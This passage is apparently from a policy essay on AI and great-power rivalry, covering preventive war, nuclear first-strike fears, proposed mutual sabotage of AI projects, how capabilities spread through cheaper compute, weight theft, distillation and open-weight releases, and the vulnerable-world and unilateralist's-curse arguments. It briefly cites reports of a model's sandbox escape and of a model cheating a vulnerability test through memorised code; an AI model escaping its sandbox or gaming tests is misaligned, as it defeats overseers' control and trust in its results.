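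But a lead in research doesn't immediately improve a country's chance of winning a war. Fearon points out in his essay for RAND that if an AI system designs a brilliant drone swarm, people still have to build factories, settle thousands of details and teach an army to use it. Karl Mueller, another contributor to the collection, wrote in 2025 that he did not expect AGI before the 2030s. He assumed that economies and armed forces would then take more than a few years to adopt it widely. On that timetable, the shift in power would be closer to the six small steps than to the single large one. Software is the main exception, because a new way of breaking into computers doesn't need a factory.

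Mueller also warns that leaders act on their expectations. A government could attack because it believed its rival was about to pull far ahead, even if it was wrong. A state that already had AGI might also attack to keep others from getting it.

Rendall and colleagues give several reasons to doubt that the United States or China would start a preventive war. Many politicians will probably dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, which makes them complacent about safety but also less likely to go to war over the technology. An attack might fail to stop the rival's programme. Both countries have nuclear weapons, so the damage from a war could far exceed half the value of what they were fighting over. However, the United States was prepared to risk nuclear war during the Cuban missile crisis, and Rendall and colleagues think a government might take a similar risk if it could see that its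 rival's AI was undergoing an intelligence explosion.

A war is more likely to start over Taiwan than with a surprise attack on a data centre. Taiwan makes a large share of the world's advanced chips, and the United States and China already disagreed about its status. An AI race gives both countries another reason to care who controls the island. Mueller adds that in a war over Taiwan, either side might attack the other's AI industry, even if AI played no part in starting the war.

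### Submarines and mobile missiles

Zwetsloot and Dafoe worried that AI could undermine nuclear deterrence by finding hidden submarines and mobile missiles. This worry has since grown into a larger argument that a state with very advanced AI might also build a nearly perfect missile defence, or break into the computers its rival would use to order retaliation.

Even a small improvement could be dangerous in a crisis. In Fearon's model, no peaceful deal can last if the advantage of striking first exceeds the two sides' combined costs of war. Suppose a state has a 70 per cent chance of winning a stake worth 1 if it strikes first and a 40 per cent chance if it strikes second. The advantage of striking first is then 0.3. If war costs each side 0.1, the combined cost is 0.2, so each side would attack to avoid being attacked. Nuclear retaliation normally makes the cost of war enormous, but a strike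 that destroyed the other side's nuclear weapons would remove most of that cost for the attacker.

In an essay for RAND, Fearon argues that AI is very unlikely to make such a strike reliable. The attacker would have to destroy submarines, mobile launchers, bombers and buried weapons at almost the same moment. Thousands of pieces of hardware would have to work as planned, and the attacker could not rehearse the whole operation. For example, if a country has 100 hidden weapons and each attack has an independent 99 per cent chance of destroying its target, the chance of destroying them all is only 37 per cent.

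The defender would also respond. It could build decoys, or choose its launchers' routes at random, so that no amount of intelligence would let the attacker predict them from the information it has. It could disconnect its command systems more thoroughly from outside networks. If missile defences became very good, it could use weapons that avoid them, such as Poseidon, the nuclear-powered torpedo that Russia has been developing. Fearon relies partly on Edward Geist, who argues that it may be impossible for any computer to combine the data needed to find every weapon.

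Fearon concludes that even a huge lead in AI wouldn't let one nuclear state conquer another. North Korea has a tiny economy, yet its nuclear weapons make it quite secure against invasion. He compares war between conventional armies to a wrestling match, which the stronger side usually wins, and conflict between nuclear states to an auction, which goes to the side willing to run the greater risk. A rich country may care less about the outcome than a poor one fighting for its survival.

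This is a strong reply, but it covers only forces that a state has deployed well. If a country has only ten weapons, the same attack would have a 90 per cent chance of destroying them all, so small nuclear powers have more reason to worry. Countermeasures also take time, and some of Fearon's are alarming, such as smuggling small nuclear devices into the rival's territory and hiding them there. He acknowledges that efforts to restore deterrence could bring new dangers, and that fear of a first strike could make each side quicker to attack in a crisis. Such fear might also lead governments to automate more of the decision to launch.

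Rendall and colleagues object to any confident prediction about superintelligence. They compare speculating about whether it could disarm a nuclear state to gorillas wondering how humans might defeat them. Fearon answers that if we assume AI can do anything the laws of physics permit, the possible threats are endless and we can't plan for them. He admits he has no countermeasure to an AI that could brainwash a country's leaders. His argument is convincing for AI that has to find submarines and build missile defences, but it can't rule out methods nobody has thought of.

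### Deterrence by sabotage

Some strategists want to use the fear of a rival's breakthrough to keep the peace. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang proposed "Mutual Assured AI Malfunction", a name adapted from the Cold War's mutual assured destruction. As Hatz (2025) summarises the idea in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, each power's most important AI infrastructure would be vulnerable to attack, which could deter every power from trying to dominate the others with superintelligence.

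The proposal addresses the commitment problem. A state that expects its rivals to sabotage any bid for dominance has little to gain by making one, so its rivals have less reason to fear a sudden shift in power. The proposal doesn't need a treaty or much trust. Sabotage is also less drastic than war, so threatening it may be more believable.

However, Rendall and colleagues say it isn't clear that the threatened cyberattacks could stop a determined programme. Even if an attack destroyed the data centre that trained a model, a copy of the model's weights might survive in another building. Missiles would do more damage, but it is hard to imagine the United States or China bombing a nuclear-armed rival over what looks like harmless research. Rendall and colleagues cite an article by Peter Wildeford and Oscar Delaney titled *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*.

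States would also have to know when to act. Everyone can recognise a nuclear attack, but a bid for superintelligence might look like an ordinary training run until very late. A nervous government could attack a harmless project or wait too long to stop a dangerous one. If the sabotage was secret, the victim might not know who was responsible, or even that it had been sabotaged.

The proposal could also create a security dilemma. Mueller describes how a state might protect its AI industry by hiding facilities, strengthening them and keeping spare capacity. These precautions are sensible against any attack, but under mutual sabotage they would also make it harder for a rival to stop a breakthrough, much as a missile defence makes it harder for the other side to retaliate. The rival might then attack before the protection was complete.

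Finally, the threat of sabotage doesn't deter both sides equally. Mueller notes that a state that is losing the race may be willing to sacrifice some of its own AI industry to cripple the leader's. This makes the weaker side's threat more credible, but the leader can't prevent sabotage by threatening to respond in kind and would have to threaten something worse. The likely result is frequent, deniable sabotage that slows AI development, with a constant risk that one attack goes too far. That might still be better than an unrestrained race, but it would be much less stable than nuclear deterrence.

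### Is there a race?

All these dangers would be smaller if the United States and China weren't racing to develop AI. The historian Niall Ferguson (2026), in *AI Is the Most Dangerous Arms Race in History*, is certain that they are. He describes two barely controlled contests, one among about five American companies and the other between the superpowers, and compares them to the nuclear rivalry of the Cold War. That rivalry eventually produced strategic doctrines and arms control to limit the danger, but he argues that AI has neither.

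Hatz reviewed 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history and reports that scholars generally agree AI competition as a whole isn't an arms race, because AI is a general-purpose technology and not a specific weapon. Hatz also cites *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory* (2021) by the defence analyst Paul Scharre. A missile is valuable mainly because of what it can do to an enemy, whereas a model that reads medical scans is just as useful to an American hospital if Chinese hospitals have one too. Calling all AI competition an arms race suggests that every Chinese success is an American loss, which could lead governments to treat ordinary trade and research as threats.

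Hatz notes that scholars who reject the label "arms race" for AI as a whole still accept that a wider technology race could include an arms race in military applications. The competition can be dangerous even if it isn't an arms race, because two countries can neglect safety in order to be first with a general-purpose technology.

Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh makes a stronger objection, arguing that the story of China racing towards superintelligence to dominate the world "is almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors" (quoted in Rendall and colleagues). There are many examples of Americans promoting competition over AI. In 2024, a commission that advises Congress on China recommended a programme like the Manhattan Project to build AGI. Donald Trump has declared "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" and Mark Zuckerberg has called for measures that "slow geopolitical rivals".

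Rendall and colleagues also cite *When the Chips Are Down* (Ó hÉigeartaigh et al., 2026), which examines the role of technology companies. Much of the lobbying comes from the industry, which stands to gain from the story because a government that fears China is more likely to subsidise AI and less likely to regulate it. Rendall and colleagues see a parallel with earlier groups that had both privileged information and a stake in exaggerating foreign threats. They acknowledge that some who promote the story sincerely believe it. The industry's interest is a good reason to check its claims, but it doesn't make them false.

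Rendall and colleagues don't see in China the secrecy and technology controls that characterised the nuclear arms race, and they find that its public statements and actions don't clearly suggest it is trying to reach superintelligence first. They add that American policy has also been inconsistent, since Washington has allowed some powerful Nvidia chips to go to China. If they are right, the United States could create the race it fears. China might see American haste as a threat and respond, which would seem to confirm the original fear.

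This evidence mostly concerns public behaviour, and a government that was secretly racing would try to look much the same. Rendall and colleagues themselves cite an NBC News report from October 2025 that China was starting to talk about superintelligence. China could also be competing hard without trying to come first. Mueller suggests that it might let the Americans make the breakthrough, learn what it can through espionage, and then put the technology to better use. Under that strategy, China would have little reason to attack American laboratories, but the United States would still have a serious rival. The available evidence supports the view that claims of a Chinese sprint to superintelligence go beyond the known facts, but it doesn't show that China would stay behind if the United States slowed down.

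### Whether a Chinese lead would be worse

Some people think the United States should race even if that makes the contest more dangerous. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made this case in the essay series *Situational Awareness* (2024), which Rendall and colleagues discuss. If superintelligence gives its owner a decisive advantage, whoever gets it first may be able to shape world politics for a very long time. An authoritarian government could use it to watch and manipulate people so effectively that no opposition ever succeeded. American restraint would then offer little protection, because the least scrupulous developer would win.

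Aschenbrenner also thinks an American lead would make AI safer, because a country that is far ahead can give up some of its lead to work on safety and has more leverage to negotiate international rules. Armstrong and colleagues' model offers some support for this. When teams know each other's capabilities, the leader in the model takes more precautions the further ahead it is.

But the same lead could make war more likely. In Fearon's account of preventive war, a state is most tempted to attack when it expects its rival to pull far ahead very soon. If the American lead were large enough to allow a long pause for safety, Beijing might think this was its last chance to act. Rendall and colleagues object that Aschenbrenner seems to assume the United States could reach superintelligence without provoking a preventive war, and then either pressure China into accepting its rules or overthrow the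 Chinese government with acceptable losses. Nuclear weapons make both outcomes doubtful.

They also question whether the US government would use its lead as Aschenbrenner hopes. In their view, the Trump administration has shown little concern about whether superintelligence would do what people want. That judgement may be slightly too harsh. The editors' introduction to Ferguson's article reports that in June 2026 Trump signed an order asking some companies to let the government review powerful models 30 days before release, although it was weaker than he had originally planned. Someone inside the United States could also use an American monopoly to seize power.

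The argument for racing is strongest if the winner can control what it builds, because otherwise it makes little difference which country the developer comes from. Rendall and colleagues argue that a race would leave less time for safety research, encourage secrecy and give the most reckless party too much influence. Suppose five developers are considering an unsafe system, and each has a 90 per cent chance of recognising the danger. If they judge independently, there is a 41 per cent chance that at least one will miss it and go ahead. This is an example of the unilateralist's curse.

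A rival's safety failure could therefore harm the United States as much as a rival's success, so Rendall and colleagues think even competing states should share what they learn about controlling AI. During the Cold War, the United States gave the Soviet Union information about the locks that help prevent unauthorised use of nuclear weapons, because a Soviet missile fired by mistake would have been a disaster for the United States too.

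## How AI capabilities spread

The first developer to reach a capability is rarely the only one to have it for long. Others can train a similar model once the cost has fallen far enough, or download a published one. They can also train a model on the outputs of a rival's model, steal the rival's weights or hire its staff. These methods differ widely in what they provide and in what developers must still supply themselves.

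### Cheaper computing and better algorithms

Training a model of a given quality gets cheaper every year, because chips do more calculations per dollar and better algorithms need fewer calculations. Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, treat the two trends together. If a developer spends i dollars, the price of hardware determines how many calculations it can afford, f_h(i), and its algorithms determine how well the resulting model performs. The performance p is therefore

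p = f_a(f_h(i)),

and both functions improve over time. Chips for machine learning doubled their calculations per dollar roughly every two years, while image-recognition algorithms halved the compute needed for a fixed accuracy every nine months. Together, these trends would cut the cost by a factor of about 3.6 a year. That is close to what happened on one standard test. Training an image classifier to 93 per cent accuracy cost over 1,000 dollars in 2017 and 5 dollars in 2021, a factor of about 3.8 a year.

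Pilz and colleagues distinguish two effects of this progress. More people can afford to train a model of a given capability (the access effect), and anyone who keeps spending the same amount gets a better model (the performance effect). Suppose the cost of a fixed capability falls tenfold a year.

| | Cost of a model that costs 1 million dollars today | What a budget of 1 million dollars would have cost at today's prices |
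|---|---|---|
| **Today** | 1,000,000 dollars | 1 million dollars |
| **In one year** | 100,000 dollars | 10 million dollars |
| **In two years** | 10,000 dollars | 100 million dollars |

After two years, a small group can spend 10,000 dollars to train a model that only a company could afford at the start. A company that still spends 1 million dollars remains well ahead, because it gets a model that would have cost 100 million at the start. At the slower rate, with training costs falling by a factor of 3.6 a year, the small group would need about 79,000 dollars.

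The access effect matters more when a harm depends on reaching a fixed level of capability, such as the ability to hack a hospital whose software is years out of date. The performance effect matters more when rivals' systems compete directly, as in a battle between drones. A leader can therefore keep its military advantage while the number of people able to attack such hospitals keeps growing.

Leaders have also widened the gap by spending more. According to Pilz and colleagues, OpenAI's GPT-3 cost about 4.6 million dollars to train in 2020, and GPT-4 reportedly cost up to 100 million in 2023. The gap narrows when performance nears a ceiling. Programs that recognise handwritten digits passed 99 per cent accuracy in the early 2000s, so the leaders had almost no room to improve and everyone else could catch up.

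A developer that waits for costs to fall still needs money, chips, data and engineers who can keep thousands of chips working together. Restrictions on chip sales can slow it down. These obstacles are much lower for some specialised models. AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, needed about a thousandth of the compute that OpenAI used for GPT-3. Smaller developers might therefore be able to build a dangerous tool for designing proteins as soon as large companies can.

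### Papers and staff

Better algorithms help a developer that is behind only if it learns about them or discovers them itself. OpenAI published the design, data and algorithms of GPT-2 in 2019, but almost none of this for GPT-4 in 2023. Pilz and colleagues think that advances in efficiency now spread mainly when employees move between companies.

Employees who move between AI developers bring methods and practical knowledge that rarely appears in papers, such as which promising experiments failed. The new employer still has to pay for the training run. Secrecy and legal agreements slow this spread, but they can't stop another team from having the same idea. An engineer can remember an idea but not a model's weights, which can number a trillion. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (Barnett and Scher, 2025) lists the security of algorithmic secrets and the security of weights as separate problems.

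### Theft of weights

A thief who copies an AI model's weights gets the whole model without paying to train it. Pilz and colleagues name competitors, states and major terrorist groups as possible thieves.

The size of a large model's weights gives their owner some protection against theft. The weights of Kimi K3, a large model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, take up about 1.56 terabytes, according to Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind*. Copying them over a connection of 100 megabits a second would take about 35 hours, and somebody might notice the traffic in that time. The thief would then need hardware to run the model, and one recommended setup for Kimi K3 uses 64 or more specialised chips.

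Stolen weights also go out of date, and a thief without the original data, code and staff has no easy way to build a successor. But a single model may be enough for a particular attack. The theft might also stay secret, in which case outsiders would underestimate how far the capability had spread.

### Training on another model's outputs

In distillation, a developer sends a stronger model many questions, collects the answers and trains its own model to produce similar ones. The new model copies the behaviour that appears in the answers, so it may miss skills the questions didn't cover. The developer also needs compute, a fairly capable model to start from and continued access to the stronger one. The stronger model's owner can block suspicious accounts or limit who may use the model.

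American companies and officials say Chinese developers do this on a large scale. Business Standard's *Kimi K3 Sandbox Escape Reignites Open AI Models Debate* reports that Michael Kratsios, the White House's science adviser, accused Moonshot of using distillation to build Kimi K3, and that Moonshot hadn't responded. Anthropic has made similar accusations against several Chinese developers. American security agencies repeated the claim about Kimi K3 in a joint advisory in September 2026. But according to Tom's Hardware, a report by Mozilla, the non-profit behind the Firefox browser, described the claim as "asserted, and unshown".

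The evidence about another Chinese developer, Z.ai, is no stronger. Researchers at the security company Graphistry suggested that Z.ai's GLM-5.2 may be a distillation of OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8, according to Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026). If they are right, distillation can be very fast, because GPT-5.5 came out less than eight weeks before GLM-5.2. Interconnects' *GLM-5.3* (2026) offers the simpler explanation that Z.ai is very good at building models, since its line of models goes back to 2021.

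If Chinese developers depend on distillation, American companies could increase their lead by cutting off access to their models, but this would make little difference if Z.ai's progress comes mainly from its own skill.

### Open-weight release

When a developer publishes a model's weights, anyone can get them without having to steal them. Running the model then takes only hardware, which can often be rented, and enough skill, which can often be hired. Barnett and Scher expect highly capable models to be released openly unless governments intervene.

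The main thing that slows the spread of AI capabilities is the developer's own decision about when to release a model. In August 2026, Z.ai held back the weights of its next model, GLM-5.3, for two weeks to test and strengthen its safeguards because the model was so good at finding and exploiting security flaws, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). Two weeks is a short delay, given that weights cannot be recalled once they are released.

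Hardware is a weaker barrier to the spread of AI capabilities. In Mozilla's comparison, the best open-weight model that fits on one server scored 10 points below the top model on a capability index, and the best that fits on a single chip scored 23 points below. These gaps may not last long. *Open-weight models*, a list of findings from the AI research group Epoch AI, includes an August 2025 estimate that frontier performance reaches consumer hardware within a year.

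### How far open-weight models lag

Epoch AI compares models using an index that combines many tests. In May 2026, it reported that the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January. In October 2025, it had put the lag at about three months.

*How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, by the British government's AI Security Institute (AISI), measured AI models' hacking skills in July 2026. AISI gave each model 70 short tasks and had models attack simulated computer networks. One attack has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. The open-weight model GLM-5.2 matched a closed model four months older on the short tasks and one almost seven months older on the networks. AISI therefore put the lag behind closed models at four to seven months, down from six to ten for open-weight models released between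 January and September 2025.

The headline range leaves out AISI's least favorable result for DeepSeek's V4-Pro. On the 32-step attack, V4-Pro did worse than a closed model that was released seven months earlier and was already behind the frontier at the time. V4-Pro must therefore have been more than seven months behind the frontier on that test.

The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) found in its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) that the model's lag depended on the subject. In October, Lee and Barry published Epoch AI's own estimate for hacking in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (2026).

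| Source | What it compares | Lag in months |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, October 2025 | General capability | About 3 |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | General capability | 4 |
| AISI, July 2026 | Hacking, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro | 4 to 7 |
| CAISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2, general capability | About 6 |
| CAISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2, hacking | About 4 |
| Mozilla, September 2026, in Tom's Hardware | Length of task a model can complete | 4.4 |
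| Lee and Barry, October 2026 | Hacking, GLM-5.3 | 6 to 7 |

The estimated lags are all a few months, but they come from different tests and don't show the gap steadily closing. They also don't measure how far open-weight models are from today's frontier. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) explains that the lag is the time since any closed model first reached the same score. GLM-5.2 scored 51 on the index used there, which a closed model had reached 3.4 months earlier, but the best closed model had already reached 60. Epoch AI's 8-point gap is about the distance between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released more than eight months apart.

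Public tests may also overstate how capable open-weight models are. On a well-known public test of software engineering, the open-weight GLM-5.2 scored 75 and GPT-5.5 scored 81 in CAISI's evaluation. On a private test that no model could have seen in training, they scored 42 and 78. *How far behind are open models* concludes that public tests understate the gap by almost a factor of two. It also warns that outside hosting companies may run open-weight models badly, which makes the models look worse than they are.

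Memorisation is a related problem. The security company Irregular found that memorised code contributed to about 80 per cent of the successful GLM-5.3 runs it examined in one test of finding vulnerabilities, according to Help Net Security's *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (2026). But memorisation can't explain everything, because GLM-5.3 and a DeepSeek model also did well in a test by the firm A Security, which built new web applications that no model could have trained on. Both matched or beat five closed models from Google, xAI and OpenAI, as Infosecurity Magazine's *Chinese AI Models Top Vulnerability Discovery New Test* reports. The test did not include Anthropic's models.

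The result can also depend heavily on which model is chosen. In a British and American test of hacking skills in July 2026, Kimi K3 scored 32.2 per cent, while top American models averaged 76.2 per cent (Shen, 2026, *China's Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*).

AISI warned that its figures couldn't be used to predict whether open-weight models would soon repeat the large jump made by Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced in April 2026 and offered only to trusted defenders. Kumari (2026), in *Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus*, reports that by August GLM-5.3 came close on one test, building complete exploits (working attacks on software flaws) in 50 of 410 attempts, compared with 56 of 410 for Mythos Preview. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026), in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*,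 conclude that the models defenders had been preparing for "have now arrived". They work for Anthropic, which competes with GLM-5.3's developer, Z.ai, and Lee and Barry's broader index suggests a longer lag. Even so, half a year is a short head start for an organisation that has to replace old software.

### The falling price of using a model

People who only want to use a capability pay to run a model, not to train it. Companies usually charge by the token, a fragment of text a little shorter than a word. But a model with a low price per token can cost more per task if it needs more tokens or more attempts, so the price per task is usually the better guide to who can afford a capability.

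AISI compared token prices and task prices for pairs of models with similar hacking skills. The token prices are the ones the developers advertised, and the task prices cover only tasks that both models in a pair solved every time.

| Open-weight model and the older closed model it matched | Price of 100 million tokens | Price per task |
|---|---|---|
| **GLM-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6** | 46 against 85 dollars (1.8 times cheaper) | 6.12 against 15.17 dollars (2.5 times cheaper) |
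| **DeepSeek V4-Pro and Claude Opus 4.5** | 1.19 against 85 dollars (71 times cheaper) | 0.28 against 12.50 dollars (45 times cheaper) |

One pair of models suggests a modest fall in price and the other an enormous one, but the models in each pair came out only four or five months apart, which is too short a period to show a trend. Much of the difference may come from what each company chooses to charge, and advertised prices may not cover costs.

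A low price per token doesn't guarantee a low cost per result. In A Security's test, DeepSeek's V4.1 Flash cost $0.81 per confirmed vulnerability, while GLM-5.3 cost $10.49, slightly more than the cheapest closed model. The firm calculated the prices in different ways and left out some of the costs of a full scan.

According to AI Central's *The AI Landscape* (2026), OpenAI has claimed that one of its cheaper models, GPT-5.6 Luna, does the work of the previous year's frontier models at about 6% of the cost. That would be a roughly 17-fold fall in cost in a year, but the figure comes from OpenAI, which sells the model. The tenfold fall in the earlier example is therefore a plausible round number, and the true rate depends heavily on the task and the models.

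### From access to effective use

Having a capability is different from gaining power from it. Michael Horowitz (2010), in *The Diffusion of Military Power*, argues that the spread of a military innovation depends on how much it costs and how much an organisation has to change to use it. Other navies could see how aircraft carriers worked, for example, but few could afford them, and those that could had to rebuild training, tactics and careers around aircraft.

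Suicide bombing, by contrast, costs very little. Horowitz argues that older groups such as the Provisional IRA and the Basque group ETA never adopted it partly because they had established ways of operating. If AI models keep getting cheaper, organisational change will become the main obstacle for armed forces too.

Jeffrey Ding (2024) applies a similar idea to whole economies in *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers*. He argues that countries rise more by spreading a general-purpose technology through many industries than by inventing it first. In the late nineteenth century, Germany led in much of chemistry, but the United States pulled ahead economically by spreading machine production across its industries, helped by a broad supply of ordinary mechanical engineers. Ding's theory supports Mueller's suggestion that China might let the Americans make a breakthrough and then put it to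 better use, provided China has enough people who can apply it.

In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor expect AI to spread through the economy over decades. They distinguish progress in AI methods from the development of useful products, and both from the slower changes people and institutions make to how they work. Factories took decades to benefit fully from electric motors because owners had to redesign buildings and production lines built around steam engines. Narayanan and Kapoor expect adoption to be especially slow where mistakes are dangerous, as in medicine.

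These histories may overstate the delay for AI, because a new model reaches existing computers over the internet and a capable one can help write the software needed to use it. Models are also becoming more useful. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026), in *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, claim that nobody did economically valuable work with DeepSeek's R1, which caused a sensation in January 2025, but that GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 can do many of the coding tasks customers pay for. This is probably too harsh on R1, but the comparison suggests that a model's test scores can far exceed its real usefulness, and that this gap can shrink within two years. Some delay would remain, because a better coding model can't retrain an army's officers or change how a ministry buys weapons.

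### Which harms the delay holds back

Slow adoption protects most against harms that only a large organisation can cause. A state that stole the weights of the world's best model would still face the delays Fearon described in building and adopting new weapons, which would give its neighbours time to respond.

Some misuses of AI require a large organisation, but that requirement offers less protection where one already exists. A secret police force that already collects phone records and camera footage could use a model to search them without changing much else. Biological weapons are a mixed case, because a small group might be enough to make one, but it would still need materials and laboratory skills that it couldn't get by downloading a model.

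Slow adoption does very little to prevent harms that a few people can cause with computers they already own. In an Anthropic test described by Kumari, a smaller version of GLM-5.3 combined two publicly known flaws into a working exploit. This took 20 minutes of human attention and eight hours of computing, and cost $20.40. In *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap*, Ament, Edelman and colleagues (2026) had GLM-5.3 build exploits for six Firefox releases, at about $1,000 each, from security fixes that Mozilla had published but not yet sent to users.

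Experts ran these tests, and a successful attack takes more than building an exploit. But a criminal gang that already breaks into computers has to change only one of its tools. Uren (2026), in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, interprets a joint warning from the cybersecurity agencies of the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of five English-speaking countries, as an admission that governments can no longer keep powerful hacking tools from people who would misuse them. Slow adoption may even help attackers, because a hospital has to test an update before installing it, while a gang can try a new exploit the same day.

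## What wide access does to attack and defence

As a dangerous capability spreads, the chance that somebody will cause a disaster with it can become high even if each owner is very unlikely to. Suppose each actor that has the capability has a chance p of causing a disaster in a given year, through malice or carelessness. If N actors behave independently, the chance that all of them avoid disaster is (1 − p)^N, so the chance of at least one disaster is

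1 − (1 − p)^N.

If p is 1 in 10,000, the danger is about 1 per cent a year with 100 actors, about 10 per cent with 1,000 and about 63 per cent with 10,000. Restraining any one of the 10,000 would lower the danger by less than 0.004 percentage points, so this risk easily passes the one-agent test.

The formula assumes that all actors are equally dangerous, that they act independently and that nobody defends against them. All three assumptions are unrealistic, but they affect the result in different ways.

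Suppose that only ten of the 10,000 actors are dangerous, and that each of those has a 10 per cent chance of causing a disaster. The average risk per actor is the same as before, and the chance of at least one disaster hardly changes, at 65 per cent. But stopping five of those ten would reduce it to 41 per cent, whereas stopping five of 10,000 equally dangerous actors would barely reduce it. The problem is therefore easier to solve when the danger is concentrated in a few actors, provided somebody can identify them.

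The assumption that actors behave independently matters more. If nobody is dangerous in nine years out of ten, but in the tenth a war or a newly published method raises every actor's chance of causing a disaster to 1 in 1,000, the average is still 1 in 10,000. The chance of at least one disaster in a given year, however, falls from 63 to 10 per cent. About ten disasters would happen in the bad year, which could be worse than one a year if hospitals or power companies can't cope with several at once.

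Defences that stop nine attempts in ten also cut the danger from 10,000 actors to about 10 per cent, the same as for 1,000 actors facing no defence. If the number of actors then grows tenfold, defences must stop 99 attempts in 100 to keep the danger at that level. Fear of punishment may lower p as well, if victims can identify their attackers.

### The vulnerable world hypothesis

In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2019) asks what would happen if a technology made mass destruction easy. He imagines that physicists in the 1930s had discovered how to set off a nuclear explosion with a piece of glass, a metal object and a battery. A government could try to ban the research or confiscate the glass, but others would rediscover the method, and somebody would use it out of hatred, for extortion or just to see what happened. Bostrom considers it a matter of luck that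 a real bomb needs several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are very hard to make.

He hypothesises that continued technological development will eventually make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless the world leaves what he calls the "semi-anarchic default condition". In that condition, states can't reliably prevent small groups from committing crimes, no authority can reliably solve global problems, and people have a wide range of motives, including a few who would destroy civilisation even if they suffered greatly for it. He defines devastation as something at least as bad as the death of 15 per cent of the world's population, or a fall of more than half in global economic output that lasts over a decade.

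The more damage a weapon does in one use, the harder it can be to make and still threaten civilisation. Bostrom compares two technologies that each require five semi-skilled people to work for a year. If the result is a single small nuclear bomb, most cities would probably survive. If it is a disease that can kill billions after one release, civilisation would probably not last more than a few years, because only one group has to succeed.

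Wide access is only one of the vulnerabilities he describes. A handful of governments could also devastate the world if technology gave a large advantage to whoever struck first. Some people fear that AI could create this advantage by finding hidden submarines.

Bostrom doesn't claim that the hypothesis is true, but he thinks it would be unreasonable to be confident that it is false. In *Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, a reply on the blog Overcoming Bias, the economist Robin Hanson doubts that small groups are becoming more destructive. He says he has not seen a data series showing such a trend for guns, bombs, poison, germs, planes, hacking or financial crashes. He also worries about designing policy around very unlikely and extreme cases.

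The demand for data is fair, but it is easier to meet for frequent harms than for rare ones. A disaster with a 1 per cent chance of happening each year has about a 60 per cent chance of not happening in 50 years, so its absence over that period would be weak evidence about the risk. Hacking is frequent enough to measure. The low price of GLM-5.3's exploits shows that one step of an attack has become cheap, but not how much damage attacks do, which is what Hanson asks about.

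Hanson's second worry is harder to dismiss. Bostrom thinks that protection against every "easy nukes" invention would need real-time global surveillance, and a government with that power could itself do enormous harm. He also mentions narrower measures, such as checking the staff of some biology laboratories, which are much easier to justify while the hypothesis remains open.

### When the least cautious party decides

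Wide access can be dangerous even if everybody means well. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) studies initiatives that any one of several people can carry out alone. One of its examples is Thomas Austin, a landowner who imported a dozen or two wild rabbits into Australia in 1859. Many others could have done so, and it took only one who thought a few rabbits "could do little harm". Publishing the weights of a powerful AI model is similarly irreversible.

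In their model, an initiative has a true value V, which may be negative. Each of N parties estimates V with a random error and goes ahead if the estimate is above zero. If F(x) is the probability that an error is smaller than x, a party correctly holds back from a harmful initiative with probability F(−V). The probability that at least one goes ahead is therefore

1 − F(−V)^N.

Suppose the errors follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, and the true value is −1. One party acting alone goes ahead by mistake 16 per cent of the time. The chance that at least one party does so is about 50 per cent with four parties and 82 per cent with ten. The risk rises even though no party has become more reckless, because the outcome depends on whichever party makes the most optimistic mistake.

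A majority vote almost removes the problem. If five parties decide separately, there is a 58 per cent chance that at least one wrongly goes ahead, but only a 3 per cent chance that a majority makes the same mistake. Parties that can't communicate can still allow for the curse by requiring a larger expected benefit before they act. Bostrom and colleagues calculate that, when good and bad initiatives are equally common, each of four parties should act only if it estimates the initiative's value at more than about 1. In the example, this cuts the chance of mistakenly going ahead from 50 to 9 per cent, while an initiative with a true value of +1 still goes ahead 94 per cent of the time.

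These figures also depend on developers making mistakes independently. AI developers often run similar tests and read the same research, so they may make the same mistake. In the extreme case where they all do, ten developers are no more likely to go wrong than one, but a vote among them gives no protection either.

Bostrom and colleagues raise a historical objection to their own argument. Much of what people now consider progress began with mavericks who ignored their contemporaries, and Daniel Ellsberg would probably not have leaked the Pentagon Papers, the secret history of the Vietnam War, if he had deferred to colleagues with the same access. *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* bases its reply mainly on this concession. Successes may be easier to remember than failures, and past societies may have been so hostile to dissent that a bias towards acting alone did them good. Neither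 point makes an irreversible release safe. Releasing a model that helps thousands of strangers to attack hospitals requires more caution than leaking documents that embarrass a government.

The curse also applies when any one party can block something useful. If every developer has to agree before any of them delays a release, the developer most pessimistic about the delay can prevent it.

### What happens when both sides search for flaws

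The discussion so far has covered only attackers' use of the new capability. In *How Does the Offense-Defense Balance Scale?*, Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019) examine what happens when attackers and defenders both invest more. They define the offence-defence balance through a function F(A, D), which gives the success an attacker can expect when it invests A and the defender invests D. They show that it can be badly wrong to assume, as many writers do, that only the ratio of A to D matters. Under that assumption, if three million dollars of attack just overcomes one million of defence, six million will just overcome two.

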